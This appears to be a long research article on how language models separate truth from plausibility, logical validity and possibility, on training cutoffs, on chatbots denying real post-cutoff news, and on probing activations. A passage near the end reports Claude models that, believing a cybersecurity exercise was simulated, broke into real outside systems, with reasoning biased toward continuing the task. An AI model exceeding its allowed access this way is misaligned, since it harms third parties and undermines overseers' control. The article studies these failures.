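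Correcting a document openly can still be a mistake. The model disobeys a user who asked for only the document's content, and the correction can cause trouble when software copies the summary into a database. The correction may also be wrong, especially if the document reports something that happened after the model's training cutoff. If the correction is clearly separate from the summary, the reader can still see what the document said.

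Forbidding comments can make summaries less faithful, as it did with Gemma 3 12B. Many of the model's summaries of documents containing stereotypes repeated the claim faithfully and added a separate disclaimer. When the instruction ruled out any knowledge, opinion or judgment of its own, the disclaimers disappeared, but the share of faithful summaries of these documents fell from 86.9 to 60.6 percent. Asking for the document's claim first and allowing a labeled comment afterwards might avoid this, but the study didn't test such an instruction.

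## Why plausible, possible and valid are not the same as true

People who want to know whether a claim is true sometimes ask a model whether the claim is plausible, is possible, or follows from something else. A model can answer any of these questions correctly without telling them whether the claim is true.

### France's longest land border

France's longest land border is with Brazil, because French Guiana, in South America, is part of France. Most people would guess Spain, so "France's longest land border is with Spain" is a plausible falsehood, and the same sentence with "Brazil" is an implausible truth.

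| Judgment | What it asks | An example that passes | Is the example true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Is it likely, given the evidence? | "This lottery ticket will lose", said of the ticket that goes on to win | No |
| Possible | Could it be so? | The capital of France is Lyon | No |
| Logically valid | Must the conclusion hold if the premises do? | All capitals are on the coast. Paris is a capital. Therefore Paris is on the coast. | The conclusion is false |
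| True | Is it so? | France's longest land border is with Brazil | Yes |

Validity is a property of arguments. The argument about Paris is valid because the conclusion can't be false if both premises are true. The first premise is false, so the conclusion can be false too. "Some cities are capitals. Paris is a city. Therefore Paris is a capital" has true premises and a true conclusion but isn't valid, because the same reasoning would make Lyon a capital.

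The premises of an argument work like a scenario that includes no facts from the real world. To judge whether the first argument is valid, a model has to ignore Paris's real location. If it labels the argument invalid because Paris is inland, the error is much the same as knowledge intrusion.

### Believable conclusions

Psychologists have long known that people mistake invalid arguments for valid ones when the conclusion is believable. For example, many people accept this argument: every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. It is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be people who aren't students. People are much less likely to accept the same argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", which makes the conclusion hard to believe. In an experiment from 1983, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions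 about 90 percent of the time. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on logical judgment a content effect.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether believability affects reasoning in five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have seen them in training, and gave the same problems to people. On syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, people and all five models were more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity. People and three of the models showed a stronger bias toward accepting believable conclusions than toward rejecting unbelievable ones.

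The effect was small when the logic was easy. Given "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", people and models nearly always chose "seas are smaller than puddles".

Familiar content also helped with the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over are D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. People do better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is a minimum age for alcohol. Models also tended to do better with realistic rules, and they generally did better than the people. Because the task compares realistic rules with arbitrary ones, the result is less informative about truth than the syllogism results are.

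### Measuring the content effect in newer models

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) repeated the syllogism test on ten open models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, then examined the models' internal workings. They built 1,280 syllogisms from chains of categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. One valid argument is "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore some dogs are cats." An invalid one is "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore some dogs are canines."

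In this test, a conclusion counts as "plausible" if it is true in the real world. Since the true conclusions are also obvious and the false ones absurd, the test can't separate the influence of truth from that of plausibility in the ordinary sense.

Their measure of the content effect compares accuracy when truth and logic agree with accuracy when they disagree. Qwen2.5-32B, answering directly, was right on 100 percent of valid arguments with true conclusions and 60.92 percent of those with false ones. For invalid arguments, it scored 98.04 percent when the conclusion was false and 67.50 percent when it was true. The content effect is the average of the two gaps:

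½ × [(100 − 60.92) + (98.04 − 67.50)] ≈ 34.8 percentage points.

A model would score 0 if it ignored whether an argument's conclusion was true, and 100 if it judged the argument only by that. The next table gives results for five of the models, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Valid argument, false conclusion: correct, direct | Same, with reasoning | Content effect, direct | Same, with reasoning |
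|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7% | 71.3% | 41.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.9% | 93.1% | 34.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.9% | 97.7% | 21.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.7% | 87.4% | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.7% | 98.9% | 18.2 | 2.1 |

### Validity and truth inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded these at the last position before the answer. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all the arguments that the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted:

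validity vector = average for "valid" − average for "invalid".

They found a second vector in the same way by showing the model single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", and asking whether each was true in the real world:

plausibility vector = average for "true" − average for "false".

Both vectors are based on the model's own answers, right or wrong, because the aim was to find how the model represents its judgments. The researchers then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In the two models they studied most closely, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64. As a control, they compared the validity vector with vectors for judging whether a request was harmless and whether one category was broader than another. Those similarities were between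 −0.17 and 0.13.

To test whether the vectors affect answers, the researchers added them to the model's activations or subtracted them while it was working, a technique called steering. In late layers, the validity vector could reverse nearly all of a model's validity judgments, and the plausibility vector could reverse nearly all of its judgments of truth. Adding the plausibility vector could also make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity vector could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, steering with one task's vector reversed more than three quarters of the answers on the other task in at least one layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half.

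Some of this overlap may come from a general readiness to approve. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and the researchers took the vectors from the point where the model was about to produce one of them. The two controls show that the overlap doesn't come from having two answer options, but neither control involves judging whether something is correct. A better control would have the model judge whether sentences are grammatical.

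The similarity predicts behavior to some extent. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 5.6 points in the content effect. The researchers also built a vector from the difference between average activations in the validity task and in the truth task. Adding it to Qwen2.5-32B reduced the content effect from 34.8 to 7.2 points but raised accuracy only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. The model made almost as many errors as before, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was true.

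Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training data. Most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so the training data contains few valid arguments with false conclusions. They didn't test this.

### Why reasoning helps when the vectors stay alike

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models, but it didn't make the two vectors significantly less similar, and steering remained just as effective. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't establish why, though their plots of the activations suggest a possible explanation. Many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" when models answered directly, but formed tight groups far from it after reasoning.

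A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the answer depends on a score

score = L + B,

where L is the evidence from logic, B is the push from believability, and the model answers "valid" if the score is above zero. For an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, L might be −1 and B might be 2, which gives 1 and the wrong answer. If reasoning changes L to −5, the score is −3 and the answer is right, even though B is the same. On this account, reasoning doesn't remove the bias, but gives the model enough evidence to outweigh it. The study can't confirm this because it recorded activations only at the end of the reasoning.

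The account also predicts that reasoning will fail when it is itself biased. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this happens often. Even when prompted to reason step by step and ignore whether the statements were realistic, models produced logical-sounding explanations for whichever answer fitted their beliefs.

One alternative is to have a separate program check the logic. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that gave entrants 960 syllogisms and lowered their scores for content effects as well as for errors. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) presents a system in which a language model translates each sentence into formal logic and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. The prover uses no information about dogs or cats, so only the translation can introduce a bias.

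### Strict logic and everyday logic

The question "Does this follow?" is ambiguous because what follows in formal logic can differ from what people accept in conversation. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So from "2 + 2 does not equal 5", it follows that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Almost nobody would accept this. People also draw conclusions that standard formal systems don't allow. If told "You may have cake or fruit", they naturally conclude that they may have cake.

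In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, four of them trained to reason before answering, on 200 such problems. On arguments like the one about the blue car, the reasoning models almost never gave the everyday answer. One accepted that "if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece" must be true because the Eiffel Tower isn't in London. This reading of "if" would make a hypothetical scenario useless, because anything would follow from a false premise.

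Instructions moved models toward formal logic more effectively than toward everyday judgment. Ozeki and colleagues scored each model on problems where the two standards give different answers, from 1 if it always followed formal logic to −1 if it always followed everyday judgment. When told to use strict formal logic, most models scored close to 1. When told to consider what people would naturally infer, none scored below about −0.65, which means none gave the everyday answer more than about 83 percent of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models stayed near zero. A third instruction, which let the model decide which standard was more appropriate, had small and inconsistent effects.

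Annotators with training in logic gave the everyday answers, and Ozeki and colleagues haven't yet checked those answers against a large sample of ordinary people. The missing check matters little for the blue car example, but it matters more for an inference such as "It might be raining, therefore it might not be raining."

### Grading the impossible

There are rough degrees of possibility. Chilling a drink with ice is ordinary, and chilling it with snow is unusual but possible. Chilling it with fire is impossible under the real laws of physics. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable under any laws of physics, because yesterday isn't the kind of thing that can chill a drink.

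In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tested whether people and models distinguish these four categories. They used matched sentences, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer, which is impossible, and one about baking a cake inside a sigh, which is inconceivable. People could tell the categories apart, but when asked how likely the events were, they rated impossible and inconceivable ones essentially the same, close to zero.

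Hu and colleagues measured the language models' surprisal instead of asking them questions. Surprisal is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable events, so the models distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones.

That order doesn't hold when an impossible sentence contains words that fit its topic. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with impossible versions that end in "brake" instead of "explorer". It tested 35 models that had not been trained for conversation. In the hardest comparison, where the impossible word was related to the topic and the possible word wasn't, no model did better than chance. Larger models did no better than smaller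 ones, and sometimes did worse.

The probability a model gives a sentence depends on much more than whether the event could happen, including how common the words are and how well they fit together. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models represent possibility separately. They took pairs of sentences from Hu and colleagues' items that differed only in category, such as one probable and one impossible event. For each pair, they subtracted the model's activations at the final full stop of one sentence from those of the other, then averaged these differences to get a "modal difference vector". To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along the vector.

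In the five models with at least two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), these vectors did at least as well as sentence probability on every distinction tested. They also handled misleading pairs like those Michaelov and colleagues used. Results for smaller models were mixed. As models grew or trained for longer, they first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

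Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The table compares predictions from one model, Gemma 2 9B, with people's answers.

| Someone is about to … | People who called it possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
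| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The row about staying awake for five days shows the difference between what people judge possible and what is possible. Almost half the participants said nobody could do it, but Randy Gardner, an American teenager, stayed awake for 11 days in 1963 and 1964. The predictions are fitted to human opinion, so a good match doesn't mean the model accurately represents the limits of the human body.

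Steering two models with the vectors pushed them toward stranger sentences, which is some evidence that the models use this information when they write. But a model could judge accurately what is possible and still not know which city is the capital of France. Lyon and Paris are both possible capitals, so the model would also need knowledge of the actual world to pick the right one.

### Questions about things that don't exist

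A claim can also seem plausible because it sounds like something from a textbook. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models from 2023 and 2024 to invent concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion, and to write multiple-choice questions that treated them as real. One model wrote a question about which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban faith. The models wrote half of the 8,840 questions directly. For the other half, they first wrote a paragraph explaining the invented concept and then based a question on it. The models then answered one another's questions without seeing the paragraphs.

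The models had no fact to know, and guessing would match the question writer's chosen answer 25 percent of the time. When the models answered, they matched it 54 percent of the time on direct questions and 86 percent on questions based on a paragraph. Three researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse.

Some questions contained clues to their answers. One began with a company that had a high rate of "Flibulation", and only one option mentioned the word. The wording of the right options also tended to be more predictable. Picking the option to which Mistral 7B assigned the highest probability as text would give the right answer to 33 percent of direct questions and 56 percent of the others. That is better than chance but well below the models' scores, and Zhou and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. They suspect that training on similar text led the models to favor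 the same plausible-sounding answers.

When Zhou and colleagues showed models a paragraph about an invented concept and asked whether the concept was real, the models often correctly answered that it wasn't. But when a question about the same concept included a fifth option saying that the concept doesn't exist, they chose that option much less often. The models' ability to identify a concept as invented often didn't affect their answers to questions about it. Similarly, some reasoning models answer questions even when their internal activity indicates that the questions are unanswerable.

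The comparison isn't quite fair, because a whole paragraph gives more clues than a short question. The answer prompt also discouraged objections by telling models to give only the letter of an option, although the fifth option let them object. Claude 3 Opus refused more often than the other models when that option was absent, answering only 44 percent of the direct questions, but it answered 87 percent of those based on a paragraph.

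### What "is this plausible?" leaves open

A model asked whether it is plausible that France's longest land border is with Spain can correctly answer yes. That might be enough for a novelist checking a minor detail, but a user who takes it as confirmation will believe something false. If the user asks the same question about Brazil, a model that judges only by how things seem will say no and cast doubt on a true statement.

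The question doesn't say which standard to use, either. The model could take it to ask whether the claim is likely, possible, consistent with the rest of a document, or believable to an ordinary reader. Ozeki and colleagues' results suggest that leaving the model to choose a standard is unreliable, so the prompt should name the one the user wants. Bertolazzi and colleagues ask whether a statement is "true in the real world", which is much clearer.

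Plausibility is an especially poor test for misinformation, because people who invent claims usually try to make them believable. Luo and colleagues found that models usually fail to flag the most plausible false documents. Prompting a model to judge only plausibility encourages it to apply a standard that these documents easily meet.

The results from *Shared Imagination* suggest asking a model whether an unfamiliar term refers to something real before asking about its properties. If the first question is "Is it plausible that Flibulation lowers profits?", the model may give a sensible-sounding answer even though "Flibulation" is a made-up word.

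## Real events that models call hypothetical

Lyon will still be where the Rhône meets the Saône next year, so a model only has to learn that once. But who governs a country or which regulation is in force can change after the training cutoff, and a released model's weights don't update to match. A user who asks whether a statement about such facts is true means true today, so the model needs today's date and information about what has happened since its training ended.

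A model can't get the current date or recent news from its weights. The date usually comes from the prompt, and news comes from search results or the user. Both reach the model as text in its context, just as a story would. A true report of a surprising event after the training cutoff can look like fiction, because it contradicts what the model learned in training and nothing the model learned supports it. A model that dismisses the report mistakes the real world for a scenario, which is the reverse of scenario intrusion.

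Sometimes the prompt doesn't mention the event. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. The European Union had set its limit at that level in February 2024, a few months after the model's knowledge seems to end. The model applied older, less protective American thresholds and didn't mention that the rules might have changed.

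### What a gap in memory is worth

If a user in January 2026 asks a model with a September 2024 training cutoff why the United States captured the president of Venezuela, the model's training data will contain no record of the event.

For events before the cutoff, a gap like this is good evidence. If the United States had captured a foreign president in 2015, the training data would be full of it, so a model that knows nothing about it can safely answer that it didn't happen. For events after the cutoff, the gap is worth nothing, because the model would have no memory of the event either way. Bayes' rule makes the difference precise:

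odds after = odds before × strength of the reports × strength of the gap.

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is if the event happened than if it didn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that the capture is real are 1 to 1,000 before any evidence, and that matching reports from several news outlets are 10,000 times more likely if it is real. The gap has a strength of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, so the reports raise them to 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. If the model instead treats 2026 like 2015 and gives the gap a strength of 0.01, the odds become 1 to 10, or about 9 percent, and the model rejects the reports as fakes.

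Without any news reports, the model has only the user's question. This is some evidence, since few people ask why an invasion happened unless they have heard of one. If the question has a strength of 50, the odds are 1 to 20, or about 5 percent. At those odds, the model shouldn't confirm the capture, but it shouldn't flatly deny it either, especially if it can run a search.

The current date determines which case applies. A model with no date in its prompt has to estimate it, and its training cutoff is a poor estimate because developers release models months after the data ends and people use them for a year or more after that.

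A date after the model's training cutoff also isn't a sign that the prompt describes a hypothetical scenario. Every real conversation with a model takes place after its cutoff, so dates in 2025 and 2026 are normal for a model trained on data up to 2024. A date from before the cutoff would be a better reason to suspect that the scenario is hypothetical.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, quotes more of the answer, in which ChatGPT attributed the "confusion" to sensational headlines, social media misinformation and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for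 military action.

Perplexity, a search service built on language models, answered that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". It suggested that contrary claims came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake, but neither he nor CJR says whether those two ran a search.

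A fact from late 2025 can't show what happened in January 2026. CJR seems too generous in calling Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it included a date. The date applied only to who was president, and the answer also included the false, undated claim that there had been no invasion.

Wired described the errors as expected for models with a training cutoff. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which wrote the CJR analysis, disagrees. It gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January and got the right answer, based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blames the automated systems that determine which questions need a search. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had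 flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources.

The retest shows that searching solves the problem, but it is weaker evidence that the decision to search is erratic. Marcus tested ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing about the errors and found that its error was already gone, which he took to mean that OpenAI had patched it. Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok its own questions within days of the capture and found most of the chatbots accurate.

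A missing search also explains only why ChatGPT didn't have the news, not why it denied it. A model with no search results can still reply that its information ends in September 2024 and doesn't cover later events.

Broader tests of chatbots on false news claims in August 2026 gave mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked the claims, while Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models.

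### Reports from users

Some users have described longer arguments with chatbots. People are more likely to post about a failure than a correct answer, so these anecdotes show that such arguments can happen but not how often they do.

In May 2026, four months after the US captured Maduro, Coleman complained on a Microsoft forum that Copilot called the capture fake news (*CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, 2026). He gave it links and screenshots from the New York Times and the Department of Defense, but it responded that the sites weren't real. When he pasted in an account from Claude, Copilot called it "fictional or hallucinated content that looks like news". The blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026) describes a similar dispute with ChatGPT.

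A failure to search can't fully explain Coleman's case, because he supplied the evidence himself. Models usually follow false documents about obscure matters, but the capture of a sitting president contradicts something a model has learned from many texts. Copilot had also denied the event earlier in the conversation, and Jeripity Venkata found that models stick to an answer somewhat more firmly when it appears as their own previous turn.

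Gemini 3 denied that the year was 2025 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it the day before its release in November 2025. It dismissed his proof and suggested that he was trying to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised. Karpathy's post prompted others to share similar attempts to convince models of facts such as who held political office, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025).

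Gemini 2.5 had made similar mistakes in April 2025. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that the model's reasoning attributed 2025 dates to a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as "about a year from now". In another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, the model reviewed a document that cited articles from January and March 2025. It correctly gave the current date as 3 April 2025, yet asked whether the document was a "scenario analysis" set in the near future, and advised treating events from those months as things that might still happen.

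### Telling the model the date

Developers often put the date in the system prompt. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, included the date, the model's knowledge cutoff, and an instruction neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after that cutoff. That instruction is sensible for a model without search, but a model with a search tool should look the claim up.

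Some ready-made prompt text for Gemini 3 Flash includes an instruction to use the supplied date when searching, followed by "Remember it is 2025 this year." If a developer left that reminder in a prompt, it would have been false from 1 January 2026. Having software fill in the date is safer.

Date lines reliably change what a model gives as the current year, but they may not change much else. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's sense of the present in two ways. One was to ask for the current year. The other was to have the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" treats the year as past and "will" treats it as future. For each year from 1950 to 2050, they compared the probabilities of past forms (was, were) with those of present and future forms (is, are, will). The implied current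 year is the first year y for which

probability of past forms after y < probability of present and future forms after y.

In 13 models that had not yet been trained for conversation, the year implied by verb tense was on average 0.85 years away from the actual training cutoff. Across 351 target years, a system prompt that named a different year changed the stated year in 94.6 percent of cases, but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7 percent. After further training on texts with shifted dates, the implied year matched the target in only one of eight models.

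A model could therefore correctly state that it is 2026 and still write about 2025 as the future, much as Gemini 2.5 did with the document. The comparison is only suggestive, because choosing a verb after "In 2025 there" is much simpler than judging a news report. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a date line makes models more likely to accept true reports of later events.

A model can mistake the date in its prompt for part of a scenario. One user who read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in February 2026 found that it treated news from that year as satire or an alternate reality, and took the date in the prompt as further evidence that it was being tested. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so an evaluation that scored only the answers would have missed the problem.

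Google Cloud warns in its prompting guide that Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by stating that crabs are fictional. It advises developers to tell the model that the provided context is "the only source of truth for the current session". The same instruction would probably help a model accept surprising news. But a model following it would also repeat any falsehood in its search results, and would accept the news only for the session, as it would a hypothetical scenario.

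The wording that worked best against false documents has the opposite problem, because it warns of errors and tells the model to prefer its own knowledge, which is out of date for events after the cutoff. A better instruction might tell the model to rely on its memory for matters settled before the cutoff and on dated reports from reliable sources for anything later. Nobody seems to have tested such an instruction, and it would work only if the prompt gave the right cutoff.

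### Finding the real cutoff

Models are unreliable sources for their own training cutoffs, and the dates developers give can also be misleading. Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench to find a model's cutoff by testing what it knows. The benchmark has 1,713 questions about events that nobody could have predicted, with about seven questions for each week from 2021 to 2025. One question asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model can answer "I don't know", and another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the correct one.

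The researchers then put the scores in order of date and use an algorithm to find sudden drops. The algorithm divides the timeline into segments so as to make a total cost as small as possible. In the usual version for detecting changes in an average, the cost is

sum of (score − average score of its segment)² + penalty × number of breaks.

Each extra break improves the segments' fit to the scores but adds a penalty, so the algorithm keeps only breaks that mark a substantial change. The table shows the results for six models, and its last column gives the share of questions each model declined to answer after the last drop.

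| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops detected | Declined after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
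| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Of the 23 tested models whose developers had declared a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date when asked for their own cutoff, and none gave a later one. One likely reason is that people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards, so the training data has little about the last months before a cutoff. Another is that much of what the data contains about chatbots describes older ones.

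A model's knowledge sometimes drops in more than one step. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 starting with events from February 2023, then to 0.05 starting with events from December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps reflect separate phases of training. But at least 13 models from nine companies show a drop at February 2023, which is hard to explain by the companies' separate training schedules. A shared cause seems more likely, such as a change in the difficulty of the questions or in the web data the companies all use.

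Refusals also complicate the results, because a developer may train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date. The model's score will then drop at that date even if it has information about later events. Answering without that information is riskier for users. On questions about events after its cutoff, gpt-oss-120b still tried to answer about two thirds, and its average score across all of these questions was 0.19 out of 2.

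One question is when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025). Pęzik and colleagues note that "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025" would be a reasonable answer from a model with older data, and that the grader might give it a high score even though it is false. Perplexity gave the same kind of answer about Maduro.

### When a record is missing an entry

A chatbot can also mislead a user by accurately quoting a regulation that has since been replaced. Some companies use a second model, called an LLM judge, to check answers before users see them, and may give it a record of which documents have been replaced. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when that record is incomplete.

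Shah and colleagues used 48 internet standards that later standards had replaced. Each question asked which document specified a technology on a given date, and the wrong answer cited the old standard. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards but no sentence that mentioned the replacement, though it could still infer the replacement from the texts. In some runs it also saw a line from the record about the cited standard. They had deleted half the replacements from this record, so for 24 wrong answers the line described an outdated standard as in force.

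| Judge | Wrong answers caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges caught fewer errors when the line was false, and also when it read "no replacement recorded", which was true. They seem to have treated a missing entry as evidence that nothing had changed, much as ChatGPT treated a gap in its memory as evidence that nothing had happened in Venezuela.

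The three commercial models recovered most of their lost catches when the judges were told that the record was incomplete or when it was labelled an unverified note, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant for Claude. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. The same changes brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Every standard wrongly flagged from the texts alone had nearly the same title as the newer one, so the judges may have relied partly on resemblance.

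The judges did use the dates. When a question asked about a time before the replacement existed, the old standard was correct, and the judges nearly always accepted it. Another open model, which Shah and colleagues tried only in a pilot study, flagged almost every old standard, whatever the date in the question.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

Models can also misjudge whether their own surroundings are real. Anthropic told several Claude models that they were in a simulated cybersecurity exercise without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet, where they broke into outside organizations' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, took the calendar date of 2026 as proof that the setting was staged, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In its fuller assessment that September, Anthropic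 showed copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident separately, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the original model clearly identified the evidence as real at only about 1 percent of its steps. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies were asked directly and the original model often didn't address the question. A second model, which spent time investigating whether the internet was real, labelled 31 percent of the evidence as real at the time and 66 percent when it saw each piece separately. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, though it had first concluded that they sincerely believed they were in a simulation. It also found weak evidence in Mythos 5's internal activity that the model was less certain than it claimed.

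## Whether the two kinds of truth are kept apart inside the model

When a model follows an instruction and says that the capital of France is Lyon, it may still represent Paris as the real capital, or the instruction may have displaced that fact for the rest of the conversation. The answer looks the same either way, but a clearer question should get the answer "Paris" in the first case and might not in the second. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by examining the numbers a model computes before it answers.

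Those numbers are the activations that the syllogism experiments also recorded. A layer's activations for one word can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a linear direction in that space is another list of numbers of the same length. If h is the list of activations and w is the direction, then

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

measures how far along the direction the point lies. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, then choose w so that the true ones score high and the false ones low. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations carry information about truth. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

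### A switch between the prompt and memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) changed activations in this way to find which part of a model determines whether it answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training. Each of their prompts contains a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", then an instruction and a question. The right answer is London if the instruction is "Only listen to the context" and Paris if it is "Ignore the context". Only the instruction changes, so any difference in the activations comes from it.

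The researchers needed models that could do this task well, so they finetuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral on the false paragraphs of Fakepedia. The finetuned models gave the right answer under both instructions on 85 to 95 percent of items.

To succeed, a model must at least find the answer in memory, find the answer in the context, and decide which to give. To locate the decision in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on the prompt with the instruction to ignore the context and saved some of its activations. They then ran it on the prompt with the instruction to use the context, replacing the activations at the same layers with the saved ones. If the answer changes from London to Paris, the activations at those layers help determine the choice.

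Patching layers 12 to 16 of the model's 32 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. These layers seem to carry the choice of source rather than the answer itself, because when the patch switched the model to the context, the context's answer remained unlikely until after layer 24. Layer 24 appears to retrieve the answer from the source selected earlier. On this account, the model selects a source and then looks up one answer, rather than carrying both "Paris in reality" and "London in the text" to the end.

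Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction at layer 16 that holds the decision. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace the activations h with

h − (u · h)u + cu.

The first two terms remove whatever h had along the direction, and the third puts in a chosen value c, which was 6 for the context and −6 for memory. When the instruction was deleted from the prompt and c was set by hand, the finetuned Llama got both answers right for 83 percent of items, compared with 95 percent with the written instruction.

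The same direction worked in models without the finetuning. In the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, setting c by hand gave 73 percent, well above what that model achieved with written instructions. Finetuning therefore seems to teach a model to use a direction it already has. Across versions of the model, those that did the task better also separated the two instructions more widely along this direction, with a correlation of 0.908. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

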